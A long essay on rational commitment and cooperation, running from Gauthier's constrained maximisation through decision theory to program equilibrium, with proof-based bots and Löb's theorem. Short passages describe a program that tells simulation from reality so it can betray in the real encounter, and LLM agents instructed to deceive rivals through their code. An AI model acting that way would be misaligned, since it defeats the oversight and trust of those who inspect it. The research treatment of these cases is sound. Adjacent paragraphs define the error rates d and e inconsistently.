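David Gauthier, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), asked what kind of agent it is best to be. A *straightforward maximiser* keeps an agreement only if keeping it is the best option at the time. A *constrained maximiser* keeps it if she expects to do better than if nobody cooperated. Mintoff (1993), in *Rational Intention, Rational Action*, stresses this comparison with the outcome in which nobody cooperates. Under this rule, Second compares the 2 it would get from sharing with the 0 it would get from mutual seizure, and disregards the 3 it could get by cheating.

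Gauthier's first argument assumes that everyone can see everyone else's disposition. A straightforward maximiser then gets 0 from every encounter in the sharing game, because nobody shares with it. A constrained maximiser gets 2 from others of its kind and 0 from everyone else. If a fraction *r* of the population are constrained maximisers, each of them expects 2*r*, which is more than 0 unless it is the only one. Gauthier concluded that constrained maximisation is the rational disposition, and that it is rational to act on a rational disposition.

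Parfit rejected the last step, arguing that a disposition can be worth having even if some of the acts it produces are irrational. In one of his examples, a robber threatens to hurt a man's family unless the man opens a safe. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly insane, so that threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is rational, but what he does under its influence is still irrational.

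In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier defended a narrower test. When the time comes to act, the agent asks whether making and keeping the promise leaves it better off than never having made it. Keeping the promise passes, because Second gets 2 rather than the 0 it would have got without promising. Carrying out a failed threat does not pass, because the agent would have done better never to threaten. Critics can still ask why Second should compare 2 with the 0 it has already avoided, rather than with the 3 it could get by breaking the promise.

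When both sides choose at once, Gauthier's definition has the same gap as the rule "I do what you do". Two constrained maximisers may never share, even when each knows the other's disposition perfectly. Mintoff discusses a repair by Richmond Campbell, who defines constrained maximisers partly by their readiness to return cooperation when they move second. Two agents can look for this readiness in each other and share if they find it. Cooperation in the simultaneous game then depends on the ability to keep a promise in the two-step game.

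Constrained maximisation is also not clearly the best disposition available. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an alternative proposed by Peter Danielson, *reciprocal cooperation*, in which an agent shares only if the other side's sharing depends on the agent's own. It does as well as constrained maximisation against other conditional cooperators and straightforward maximisers, and it gets a payoff of 3 instead of 2 against someone who shares unconditionally. If the argument from advantage is sound, it may support keeping one's word only to those who would otherwise retaliate.

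### Resolute choice

McClennen (2009), in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, discusses Gauthier's claim that an agent can rationally choose by a fair scheme instead of maximising its own payoff. In McClennen's own theory, a *sophisticated* chooser predicts what it will want later and discards any plan it would not carry out. A *resolute* chooser picks the best plan and follows it because it decided to.

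A sophisticated Second foresees that it will seize, so it gives up on sharing and gets 0. A resolute Second plans to share if First shares, does so, and gets 2 without a commitment device. The resolute agent is better off than the sophisticated one both when it plans and when it acts, because by the time the sophisticated agent acts, First has already seized. McClennen therefore thinks resoluteness serves an agent's own ends better than sophistication does.

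Michael Bratman, in *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (1998), doubted that this reasoning covers the toxin. Someone who resists a third glass of wine will be glad the next day, but someone who drinks the toxin will wish they hadn't, because the money was already theirs. Second's case looks more like the toxin, since after sharing it will see that it could have had 3. A defender of resolute choice can answer that an agent known to reason this way would never have been offered the 3, but this answer works only if First can tell such agents from those that would share.

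### Functional and updateless decision theory

In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made this dependence on prediction part of their definition of rational choice. On their view, an agent's decision is the output of a procedure that may also determine other things, such as a prediction someone made by modelling the agent. The agent should choose the output that would lead to the best overall results, given everything the procedure influences.

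In their version of the hitchhiker problem, the ride costs $1,000, payable on arrival. Being left in the desert is as bad as losing $1,000,000, and the driver detects lies with 99 per cent accuracy. An agent whose procedure outputs "pay" loses $10,990 on average, mostly because the driver misjudges it one time in a hundred. An agent whose procedure outputs "don't pay" loses $990,000 on average. An agent that follows functional decision theory therefore pays, even though it is already in town. Gauthier needed an extra argument to show that acting on a rational disposition is itself rational, whereas this agent evaluates the disposition and the act together.

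*Updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai proposed on the forum LessWrong in 2009, reaches the same result by different reasoning. The agent compares policies, which specify what to do after each possible observation, using the probabilities it held before observing anything. The best policy includes "pay if I get home", so the agent still pays after learning that it is home.

William MacAskill objected to functional decision theory with a case called *Bomb* (2019). An agent must take one of two boxes. The left box is free but visibly contains a bomb that will kill the agent, and the right box costs $100. A predictor that errs once in a trillion trillion times put the bomb there only if it expected the agent to choose the right box. An agent that follows the theory takes the left box, even though this kills it, because almost every agent with that policy finds no bomb and saves $100. MacAskill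 considers this absurd. Defenders reply that he has chosen an extremely rare case in which the predictor errs. The hitchhiker who pays is in a similar position, accepting a loss when it is too late to affect the prediction. Anyone who accepts one verdict and rejects the other needs to explain how the cases differ.

A functional agent keeps its promise to pay only because the driver's judgement depends on the procedure that will decide whether to pay. If the driver chose passengers by their clothes, that procedure would not affect whether the agent got a ride, and the agent would keep its money. A rival that relies on superficial signs should therefore worry that the agent may break a promise it would have kept with a better judge of character.

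### How accurately must the rival judge?

Suppose the two sides choose at once. A rival shares with probability 1 − *e* when it faces an agent that will share, and with probability 1 − *d* when it faces one that will seize. So *e* is how often it wrongly withholds from a sharer, and *d* is how often it withholds from a seizer. The agent's expected payoffs are

sharing: 3(1 − *e*) − 1

seizing: 3(1 − *d*).

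Let *d* be the probability that the rival shares with a sharer, and *e* the probability that it shares with a seizer. Being a sharer pays if and only if *d* − *e* is at least 1/3, the cost of sharing divided by its benefit. When *d* is 0.9 and *e* is 0.1, a sharer gets 1.7 and a seizer gets 0.3. When *d* is 0.5 and *e* is 0.2, a sharer gets 0.1 less than a seizer. The rival's general kindness or suspicion makes no difference. It pays to seize against a rival that shares with everyone or with nobody, because *d* − *e* is zero in both cases.

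Second's position is slightly better in the two-step game than in the simultaneous one, because it can seize back if First misjudges it. An agent that keeps its word gets 2(1 − *e*) and one that breaks it gets 3(1 − *d*), so Second does at least as well by keeping its word if 3*d* − 2*e* is at least 1. If First is equally good at recognising both kinds of agent, it has to be right at least 60 per cent of the time, rather than two thirds. In Yudkowsky and Soares's desert, accuracy above about 50.03 per cent is enough, because the ride is worth a thousand times the payment.

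These thresholds show which kind of agent does better, but they don't give a causal Second that already has First's share a reason to return it.

Gauthier did a similar calculation for a mixed population whose members recognise each other imperfectly. Let *r* again be the fraction of constrained maximisers. When two of them meet, they recognise each other and share with probability *p*, and otherwise both seize. When a constrained maximiser meets a straightforward one, it fails to see the danger with probability *q* and gets exploited. In the sharing game, a constrained maximiser expects 2*rp* − (1 − *r*)*q*, and a straightforward maximiser expects 3*rq*. The constrained maximiser does better if

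*p*/*q* > 3/2 + (1 − *r*)/(2*r*).

The first term on the right is the gain from exploiting someone divided by the gain from cooperating, both measured relative to the payoff from mutual seizure. The second term is the loss from being exploited divided by the gain from cooperating, multiplied by the ratio of straightforward maximisers to constrained ones. Gauthier's general condition for any Prisoner's Dilemma has the same two terms. When *p* is 0.6 and *q* is 0.2, the payoffs are as follows.

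| Fraction of constrained maximisers | Constrained maximiser expects | Straightforward maximiser expects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −0.06 | 0.06 |
| 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.90 | 1.06 | 0.54 |

Agents with the same skill at judging others can therefore gain from being trustworthy in one population and lose from it in another. Koons (1994) summarises Gauthier's requirement as each side having a reasonably good chance of identifying the other's type, but how good that chance must be depends on how many trustworthy agents are in the population.

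Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, adds the possibility of accidental exploitation, which Gauthier left out, as when one constrained maximiser shares with another that misreads it and seizes. In the sharing game, this correction raises constrained maximisers' average payoff, because a pair gets 2 in total when only one shares and nothing when both seize.

Franssen's main and more serious criticism is that Gauthier's reasoning works only for a single actor joining a population of simple rule-followers, and fails when everyone chooses strategically. Mintoff similarly objects that Gauthier treats the number of constrained maximisers as fixed, although the other agents are supposed to be choosing their dispositions too.

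If every agent chooses its disposition, the choice is itself a game. With the same *p* and *q*, two constrained maximisers get 1.2 each, and two straightforward ones get 0. In a mixed pair, the constrained maximiser gets −0.2 and the other gets 0.6. Each agent therefore does best by choosing the disposition that everyone else has. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after two hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Imperfect recognition has turned the Prisoner's Dilemma into a problem of mutual confidence. This is progress, because mutual trust is now stable, but mutual distrust is stable too, and rationality alone does not determine which one results. An agent that thought both dispositions equally likely in its rival would choose to be constrained, as the table's third row implies.

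### Translucent players

Halpern and Pass (2018) also model agents that are partly visible to each other, in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*. They call players *translucent* if they may believe that a change in their own strategy would lead others to change theirs. In their example, two firms each decide whether to cooperate with the other or sue it. Suing brings a small reward, and being sued brings a large penalty. Each firm must discuss its decision with its board, and the decision may leak. If a firm believes that a leaked plan to sue would make the other sue too, it cooperates when the penalty multiplied by the chance of a leak is greater than the reward. They also remark that two countries might both benefit from spying on each other.

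With a reward of 1 and a penalty of 3, each payoff in the firms' game is 2 less than the corresponding payoff in the sharing game. A firm that expects the other to cooperate will therefore cooperate if it thinks the chance of a leak is above one third.

Halpern and Pass then ask what players could do if all of them were rational, believed that the others would stay rational whatever they themselves did, believed that the others believed this, and so on. Such players can use any strategy left after repeatedly removing those whose best possible result is worse than the worst possible result of some alternative. Sharing remains because its best result is 2 and the worst result of seizing is 0, but seizing remains too. Belief in each other's rationality therefore allows translucent players to share but doesn't require it, whereas ordinary opaque players must seize.

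In *Translucent Players*, Capraro and Halpern (2018) derive an exact condition for rational cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A player intends to cooperate and thinks the other will cooperate with probability *β*. It also thinks that if it changed its mind, the other would notice with probability *α* and defect. Cooperating is worth *βb* − *c* and defecting is worth (1 − *α*)*βb*, where *c* and *b* are again the cost and benefit of cooperation. Cooperation is therefore rational if *αβb* is at least *c*. In the sharing game, *αβ* must be at least 1/3, which is the same as the earlier condition because *αβ* equals *d* − *e*.

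Whether an agent should share depends on both how likely its rival is to cooperate and how likely the rival is to notice a change of mind. If the agent puts the chance of cooperation below one in three, it should seize the resources even if the rival would certainly notice. If it puts that chance at 80 per cent, it should share as long as it expects the rival to notice a change of mind at least about 42 per cent of the time.

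Capraro and Halpern stress that only the player's beliefs matter, and that these may be wrong. They use the model to explain why people cooperate in anonymous experiments, where nobody can see their faces, suggesting that people may carry over habits of belief from everyday life. In support, they cite two kinds of evidence in the conference version of *Translucent Players* (2016): experiments by Gilovich and colleagues in which liars overestimated how easily others could detect their lies, and studies in which pictures of watching eyes made people more generous. The evidence from watching eyes is weaker than it looked, because Northover and colleagues found no reliable effect in *Artificial surveillance cues do not increase generosity* (2017).

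If people do overestimate how easily others can read their intentions, this may explain a good deal of human honesty. But this overestimate is a poor basis for a credible commitment, because an agent that learned how rarely others saw through it would lose its reason to share.

### Seeming trustworthy without being so

The obvious objection to all these arguments is that Second gains when First believes it will keep its word, but only loses by keeping it. A perfect impostor, which First trusts as often as a genuine promise-keeper, gets 3(1 − *e*), while the promise-keeper gets 2(1 − *e*). The impostor gets 50% more however good First is at recognising honest agents.

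One reply is that good impostors may be rare. If First trusts honest agents 90 per cent of the time, an honest Second expects 1.8. An impostor does better only if it fools First more than 60 per cent of the time, or more often still if the disguise takes effort or resources. Robert Frank argued in *Passions within Reason* (1988) that people who would feel guilty about cheating show it in ways that are hard to fake, so they win partners that a calculating person would lose. This is an empirical claim about people, and it need not hold for firms, states or machines.

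Gauthier added that constrained maximisers have good reason to get better at judging others. But impostors have equal reason to get better at deceiving them. Frank also pointed out that scrutiny takes effort. As honest agents become more common, people check less carefully and cheating becomes more profitable, so he expected both honest and dishonest types to persist. First therefore can't assume that dishonest agents will have died out.

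The objection is harder to answer if Second sincerely becomes a constrained maximiser, First judges it correctly and shares, and only then does Second reconsider. Kavka's argument rules this out for an agent that plans the reversal, since it never had the intention, but not for one that hasn't thought that far ahead. Koons starts from the idea that agents can alter their own decision-making, which lets a straightforward maximiser become trustworthy but could also let it change back once it can get 3.

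First therefore has to judge how Second will decide when it would gain by breaking the promise, and the *d* in the earlier conditions must include late changes of mind as well as planned betrayals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discussing Danielson's work, suggests that transparent agents may do better with fixed rules of action than with intentions they remain free to drop. The clearest example of such a rule is a program that the rival can read and the owner can no longer change.

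## What could rivals agree to if each could read the other's code?

Suppose each side hands its decision to a computer program, each program can read all of the other's code before acting, and neither owner can change its program afterwards. This is the best case for inspection, because the rival's decision procedure is completely visible and fixed.

In a *program game*, each player submits a program that takes the other program's code as input and outputs an action. The players then get the payoffs those actions produce in the sharing game. A *program equilibrium* is a pair of programs such that neither player gains by submitting a different one. It is a Nash equilibrium in which the players choose programs instead of actions. A player who switches programs may also change what the rival's program does, whereas a player who switches from sharing to seizing in the original game has no effect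 on the rival's action.

Programs also give a definite meaning to rules like "I will share if you will". Each program's text exists before either one runs, so a program can respond to the rival's text rather than to a choice the rival hasn't made yet.

The term "program equilibrium" comes from Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004), but the idea is older. Oesterheld's *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) credits R. Preston McAfee (1984) and J. V. Howard (1988) with first showing that programs that can read each other's code can cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Ariel Rubinstein published a general theorem about program games in 1998.

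### Sharing only with an exact copy

All four used essentially the same program, which shares if the rival's program is identical to it and seizes otherwise. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues call it CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). Tennenholtz based his version on John von Neumann's observation that a program is both instructions to run and a file that programs can read and compare.

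If both players submit CliqueBot, the two texts match, both programs share, and each player gets 2. If one player submits anything else, the texts no longer match, so the other player's CliqueBot seizes. The player who switched then gets 0 if its new program seizes and −1 if it shares. Both are worse than 2, so neither player gains by switching. Two self-interested players can therefore share in a single encounter, without repetition or an outside penalty.

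Tennenholtz extended this to a *folk theorem*, a result about the full range of payoffs that equilibria can support. A player's threat point is the lowest payoff the others can hold it to when it responds as well as it can. In the sharing game this is 0, because a player whose rival seizes can seize too. Under the theorem, any payoffs the players could produce by each choosing an action, or a random mix of actions, can arise in a program equilibrium if and only if every player gets at least its threat point. The proof uses a longer version of CliqueBot that plays its part of the agreed outcome if all the texts match. If one player's text differs, the other programs hold that player to its threat point.

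In the sharing game, suppose A's program shares with probability *x* and B's with probability *y*. A's expected payoff is then 3*y* − *x*, and B's is 3*x* − *y*. Any pair of probabilities that gives both at least 0 can occur in equilibrium.

| A shares | B shares | A expects | B expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| always | always | 2 | 2 |
| always | half the time | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| always | a third of the time | 0 | 2.67 |
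| never | never | 0 | 0 |

Full inspection can therefore support an equal division, but it can just as well support a very unequal one, or none at all.

A more immediate weakness of CliqueBot is that it compares programs' text and ignores what they do. If one player adds a space or renames a variable, both programs seize and both players get 0. Two designers who independently thought of the same rule would almost certainly write it differently. Barasz and colleagues compare a population of such programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques". A designer could add a list of other acceptable programs, but someone would have to work out in advance which ones to include.

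### Programs that look for proofs

A more robust program would respond to what the rival's code does, regardless of how that code is written. It could do this by running the rival's code, but if the rival's program does the same, the first program runs the second, which runs the first, and so on without end.

Barasz and colleagues use proofs instead. Their program FairBot searches for a proof that the rival will share with it. FairBot shares if it finds one and seizes otherwise. The proofs are written in a formal system, which is a set of axioms and rules of inference precise enough for a computer to check any proof. Their main example is Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. It can express facts about programs and proofs because both are texts, and any text can be coded as a number.

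As long as the formal system proves only true statements, nobody can exploit FairBot, because it shares only when the rival will share too. A rival therefore can't get 3, the payoff for seizing while FairBot shares. It gets 2 if both share, 0 if both seize, and −1 if it shares but FairBot can't prove that it will.

Vladimir Slepnev showed in an unpublished draft that two FairBots share when they meet. Each shares if it can prove that the other shares. The result is not obvious, because mutual seizure also seems to fit this rule, with each bot's search for a proof failing because the other's fails. Slepnev's proof depends on a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

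### Löb's theorem

□*P* means "the formal system can prove *P*". According to Löb's theorem, if a system that includes Peano Arithmetic proves □*P* → *P* ("if *P* is provable, then *P*"), it also proves *P*.

A sound system can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P*" only for statements *P* that it can prove anyway. This seems odd at first, because the conditional seems to express only confidence in the system's own proofs. The same fact limits how far an agent can trust a successor that reasons as it does, but it is useful for FairBot.

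The proof uses a sentence *Ψ* that refers to itself. Logicians can construct *Ψ* so that the system proves it equivalent to "if *Ψ* is provable, then *P*", or □*Ψ* → *P*. The proof assumes that the system also proves □*P* → *P*, and goes as follows.

1. Suppose *Ψ* is provable. Then □*Ψ* → *P* is provable too, because the system can prove that the two are equivalent.
2. If *Ψ* is provable, the system can also prove that it is, since checking a proof is a mechanical task. So □*Ψ* is provable.
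3. From □*Ψ* and □*Ψ* → *P*, the system can derive *P*. So if *Ψ* is provable, *P* is provable.
4. By assumption, if *P* is provable, then *P* is true. So if *Ψ* is provable, then *P*.
5. Step 4 is exactly what *Ψ* asserts. The system can carry out steps 1 to 4 itself, so it proves *Ψ*.
6. Since *Ψ* is now provable, the system proves □*Ψ* as well, and by step 4 it proves *P*.

### Why two FairBots share

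Let *A* be the statement "the first FairBot shares with the second" and *B* be "the second FairBot shares with the first". The formal system can prove each of these lines from the two programs' code.

1. □*A* → *B*, because the second FairBot shares if it can prove that the first one does.
2. □*B* → *A*, for the same reason with the programs reversed.
3. (□*A* and □*B*) → (*A* and *B*), by combining lines 1 and 2.
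4. □(*A* and *B*) → (□*A* and □*B*), because anyone who can prove two statements together can prove each separately.
5. □(*A* and *B*) → (*A* and *B*), from lines 3 and 4.

Line 5 has the form that Löb's theorem requires, with "*A* and *B*" in place of *P*, so the system proves that both FairBots share. Each program's search finds this proof, so each one shares.

No similar argument leads to mutual seizure, because FairBot needs a proof to share but not to seize. Two FairBots also form a program equilibrium, since no other program could get more than 2 from FairBot.

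The derivation doesn't require the two programs to have the same text. FairBots written in different programming languages share with each other, and they can even use different formal systems, provided that both systems can prove everything in some common system strong enough for the argument. This solves CliqueBot's main problem, because a player's program can decide whether to share with unfamiliar code by what it can prove about that code's behavior.

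### A rival that shares with everyone

FairBot also shares with a program that always shares, so its owner gets 2 instead of the 3 available from not sharing. Barasz and colleagues consider this a fault and explain why with a deliberately silly example. Someone with a cold decides whether to go out and infect other people, and the virus either mutates into something worse or does not. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma against a rival that always cooperates. Nobody would feel obliged to spread the virus in return for it not mutating, because nothing the person does affects whether it mutates.

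Their improved program, PrudentBot, shares only if it can prove both that the rival shares with it and that the rival seizes against a program that always seizes. The second condition excludes rivals that share unconditionally. PrudentBot shares with itself and with FairBot, takes 3 from an unconditional sharer, and never shares with a program that seizes from it. It behaves much like the reciprocal cooperators that Danielson proposed as an improvement on Gauthier's constrained maximisers.

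PrudentBot needs a slightly stronger formal system for its second proof. To prove that FairBot seizes against an unconditional seizer, PrudentBot must prove that FairBot's search fails. An inconsistent system can prove anything, so the search is only sure to fail if Peano Arithmetic is consistent, and Peano Arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency (unless it is inconsistent). PrudentBot therefore adds the consistency of Peano Arithmetic as an axiom for this step.

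The test against a third program is necessary. Barasz and colleagues prove that a program of this type cannot both share with FairBot and seize from an unconditional sharer if it considers only how the rival treats it. They also point out that no program does best against every possible rival, because for any program, somebody could write a rival that shares with every program except that one.

### Proofs of limited length

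FairBot and PrudentBot are idealised, because a search through proofs of every length may never end. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study versions that stop. Their bounded FairBot, which Duclaux and colleagues call DupocBot (for "defect unless proof of cooperation"), checks every possible proof of up to *k* characters and seizes unless one shows that the rival will share.

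Two DupocBots share if *k* is large enough, which follows from a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, roughly 95 per cent guessed instead that both searches would fail to find a proof and both programs would seize.

CupodBot, short for "cooperate unless proof of defection", reverses the rule and shares unless it finds a proof of up to *k* characters that the rival will seize. For large *k*, two CupodBots both seize, even though CupodBot sounds like the friendlier program and never seizes from a rival that shares. A short enough proof that both will seize would make both seize, and the bounded version of Löb's theorem shows that, because of this, such a proof exists. Programs like these do better when they require proof before sharing rather than before seizing.

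Critch and colleagues think institutions could learn from this. An organisation that cooperates only because it knows too little to predict betrayal may stop once it can see how its partner works. They suggest that two institutions could inspect each other and sign a statement that each will cooperate if it concludes that the other will, and that both will therefore cooperate. The statement is circular, but in the same way as the FairBots' proof. The argument for institutions is weaker than the theorem, though, because DupocBot has to share when it finds a proof, while a board of directors can read the statement, believe it and still vote to break the deal.

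In 2022, Critch and colleagues conjectured that when DupocBot meets CupodBot, DupocBot seizes and CupodBot shares. Duclaux and colleagues have since proved this for a formal system that they designed. Swapping the words "share" and "seize" throughout DupocBot's code turns it into CupodBot. The system's axioms treat the two actions symmetrically, so the same swap turns any proof into another valid proof of the same length. The two programs must therefore take opposite actions when they meet. DupocBot never shares with a program that seizes from it, so it must be the one that seizes. Its owner gets 3, and CupodBot's owner gets −1.

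CupodBot loses even though it can read all of DupocBot's code. DupocBot will seize, but no proof of this is short enough for CupodBot to find. DupocBot seizes because its own search for a proof fails, and proving that a search up to a given length finds nothing can take a proof longer than that length.

The same difficulty can prevent sharing. Duclaux and colleagues describe a program that looks for a proof that its rival is CupodBot, seizes if it finds one, and otherwise shares. This program shares with DupocBot. But to confirm this, DupocBot must prove within its limit that the program's search fails, and whether such a proof exists depends on an unsolved problem in logic. DupocBot may therefore seize from a rival that would have shared, even though each can read the other's code.

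Arguments like these are easy to get wrong, so researchers have begun to check them with Lean, a programming language whose software verifies every step of a proof. Duclaux and colleagues' Lean code runs to about 159,000 lines, most of them written by AI agents over about two months. Their work also corrected a mistake by Critch and colleagues about a program that seizes if it can prove "if I share, the rival will seize". Critch and colleagues expected this program to share with a rival that always shares, but it seizes. In logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so a proof that the program seizes would also prove the condition and make it seize, and by Löb's theorem this means that it does seize.

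*Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, also from 2026, gives hand-written Lean proofs of the outcomes of all 45 pairings among nine programs. An automated system then started from descriptions of the strategies in ordinary language and proved 40 of the 45 outcomes again. A rival may soon be able to automate most of this proving, at least for small programs.

### Simulating the rival

A program can also run its rival's code without getting stuck in an endless loop if it sometimes acts without running that code. Oesterheld proposed such a program in 2019. With a small probability *e*, it shares. Otherwise, it simulates the rival's program facing this one and copies the rival's choice.

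When two of these programs meet, the first may simulate the second, which may simulate the first, and so on. At each level the chain stops with probability *e*, so the chance that it continues beyond *n* levels is (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. With *e* at 0.1, a program needs ten runs on average, counting its own. The last program in the chain always shares, and each earlier program copies the one it simulated, so both players' programs are certain to share.

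Now suppose one player submits a different program, which shares with probability *p*. The simulating program shares with probability *e* + (1 − *e*)*p*, so the player who switched expects

3[*e* + (1 − *e*)*p*] − *p* = 3*e* + (2 − 3*e*)*p*.

The player's payoff rises with *p* if *e* is below 2/3, so the player does best by always sharing, which earns 2. If *e* is above 2/3, the payoff falls with *p* and the player does better by always seizing. The simulating program can therefore sustain sharing for any *e* above 0 and up to 2/3. In a general donation game with cost *c* and benefit *b*, the limit is 1 − *c*/*b*, so with a cost of 2.7 and a benefit of 3, *e* could be no higher than 0.1.

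A lower *e* gives less away to rivals that always seize, but makes the simulation take longer. On average, such a rival gets 3*e* and the simulating program's owner gets −*e*, whereas FairBot loses nothing to such a rival.

The method also requires that the rival's program cannot tell a simulation from the real encounter. In the program game, the program receives the same input in both. A program that could tell them apart, say by checking a clock, might share in every simulation and then seize the resources in the real encounter.

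Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, asked how much of Tennenholtz's folk theorem still holds when programs rely on simulating each other. Oesterheld's original program looks only one step back, which limits the outcomes it can enforce. It also works poorly with more than two players, because with three, each simulation may start two more and the process may never finish.

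Their improved program draws a random number of imaginary earlier rounds. It then simulates every player's program through those rounds and responds to the whole history, as if playing a repeated game that might end after any round. If all the programs can read the same random numbers, they can support every payoff combination in Tennenholtz's theorem that gives each player strictly more than its threat point.

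Without shared random numbers, simulation can't support all of these outcomes, because the punishing programs respond to a simulated move that is independent of the deviating player's actual move. Cooper and colleagues give an example in which three pirates can take 10 gold pieces each by cooperating. One pirate submits a program that defects three-quarters of the time. The others sometimes punish that pirate after cooperation and sometimes fail to punish a defection, and the pirate averages more than 10 pieces whatever punishment they choose.

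This limit does not affect the sharing game, because each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions, one from each player's action. Cooper and colleagues show that shared randomness is unnecessary in games of this form. Only the average amount of punishment matters, so it makes no difference whether punishment coincides with a real deviation.

### Do independently designed programs share with each other?

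Oesterheld shows that two rivals can still share if they submit sensible programs that use different methods. Take DupocBot and the simulating program, and let *G* be "the simulating program shares with DupocBot". If *G* is provable, DupocBot shares. If DupocBot shares, the simulating program also shares, either at once or by copying DupocBot's choice. So if *G* is provable, *G* is true. By Löb's theorem, *G* is therefore provable, and both programs share.

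The original PrudentBot would seize from the simulating program, because that program occasionally shares even with a rival that always seizes. Oesterheld's version only requires the rival to seize from an always-seizing program with high probability, and the required probability is at most 1 − *e*. With this small change, all the proof-based programs he considers and the simulating program share with one another.

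The table gives the payoff to the owner of the program in each row, with *e* at 0.1 and Oesterheld's version of PrudentBot.

| | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot | Simulating program | Always shares | Always seizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 3 | 0 |
| FairBot | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| PrudentBot | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Simulating program | −0.1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | −0.1 |
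| Always shares | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| Always seizes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 3 | 0 |

PrudentBot does at least as well as FairBot against every rival in the table. Both programs are good choices for a player who doesn't know which robust program to expect. CliqueBot suits only a player who is fairly sure of meeting an exact copy.

### Which equilibrium would they reach?

Reading each other's code makes sharing possible but doesn't rule out mutual seizure. Two programs that always seize are still a program equilibrium, because neither player can gain by replacing only its own program.

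Duclaux and colleagues examined how serious this is with a set of eight programs and the same payoffs as the sharing game. They found three groups of equilibria. In one, both sides always share and get 2. In another, both always seize and get 0. The third is a single equilibrium in which players choose among programs at random, both sides share 11 times in 18, and each gets 1.5 on average. Only DupocBot appeared in every fully cooperative equilibrium, and each player submitted it at least one time in nine in those equilibria.

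Duclaux and colleagues then simulated populations in which programs that earned more than average became more common. Every population they started from a random mix of the eight programs ended in full sharing. With a set of ten programs, 97.5 per cent did. Two of the outcomes among the eight programs depend on the unsolved problem about proof length. When they made the opposite assumption about that problem, 95.9 per cent of populations still reached full sharing.

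This is encouraging about the choice between sharing and seizing, but it doesn't help rivals decide how to share. Every program in the set either shares or seizes outright, so none could hold out for an unequal division. According to Tennenholtz's theorem, a player could submit a program that shares only half the time and seizes unless the rival always shares. If both players do this, both get 0. Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that their programs don't solve the bargaining problem that players face in games with several attractive outcomes.

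### Programs too large for proofs

The proofs above concern programs of a few lines. Cooper and colleagues object that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything useful about the output of a large neural network, the kind of program behind current AI systems. The network's behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers set during training, and nobody has a short description of what those numbers do.

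Critch and colleagues do answer the related complaint that searching through every possible proof takes far too long. The search can try proofs in any order, so DupocBot finishes almost immediately if its designers supply the right one at the start. But nobody has such a proof for a large network. Simulation avoids proofs, but each side would have to give the other a working copy of its network and the exact input that network will receive.

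The network could also write a short program and let that program act. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can read and write such programs. The reading test used 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library. Given a strategy's code, a model had to predict whether the strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against a rival that always cooperates.

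The best model the researchers tested, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 87.6 per cent of the time. It still scored 84.2 per cent after they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, so it wasn't just recognising famous strategies by name. Weaker models improved greatly when asked to reason step by step. Mistral Small went from 40.2 to 79.7 per cent on the original code. Models made more mistakes on strategies that involved chance.

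If errors were equally common in both directions, even 84 per cent accuracy would be well above the two-thirds needed to make sharing worthwhile in the simultaneous sharing game. But the people who wrote the library were not trying to mislead a reader, whereas a rival that hoped to seize would have good reason to write code that looked cooperative.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write Python programs to play ten rounds of either the Prisoner's Dilemma or the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid and can collect coins of their own colour or, at their rival's expense, coins of the rival's colour. The agents played ten matches, reading the rival's code after each one and writing a new program for the next. Some agents were told only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where it helped. The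 experiment was run ten times for each pairing.

The deceptive agents tried to exploit their rivals more often than the other types, but did not earn substantially more than the agents they faced. All three types did best when paired with a cooperative agent. In an evolutionary simulation based on these payoffs, the plain payoff maximisers took over in the Coin Game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, and so was a population of deceptive ones.

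These results are limited evidence about program equilibrium, because each match lasted ten rounds and a program could respond to what its rival had done without reading its code. Programs increasingly did so, analysing the rival's code much less after the first match. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they also became simpler, often settling on variants of tit for tat, which copies the rival's last move. The experiment also used no formal proofs. It shows that language models from 2025 could write workable strategies and react to a rival's code, but not that they would find and keep a deal in a single encounter, where reading the code is the only protection.

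### Is the code shown the code that runs?

Everything so far assumes that the program a player shows is the program that acts. Barasz and colleagues list this perfectly reliable exchange of code among the most artificial features of their model. Tennenholtz assumes that a single computer receives both programs, lets them read each other, and runs them, but he adds that the computer doesn't need the authority to carry out the actions they select. If the owners carry out the actions themselves, either can seize the resources even after their program has selected "share".

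A player who can do this will show its rival FairBot and run a program that always seizes. The display is then cheap talk.

Suppose an agent sees that its rival has submitted FairBot, and thinks there is a probability *q* that this code will determine the rival's action. The agent is then in the same position as First in the two-step game. If *q* is above one third, it should submit a program that FairBot can prove will share. Proofs about FairBot don't affect *q*, because they establish only what the code would do if it ran, and a dishonest rival can show the same code as an honest one. To raise *q*, the agent needs evidence about the machine that will run the program and about who can change the program or override its output.

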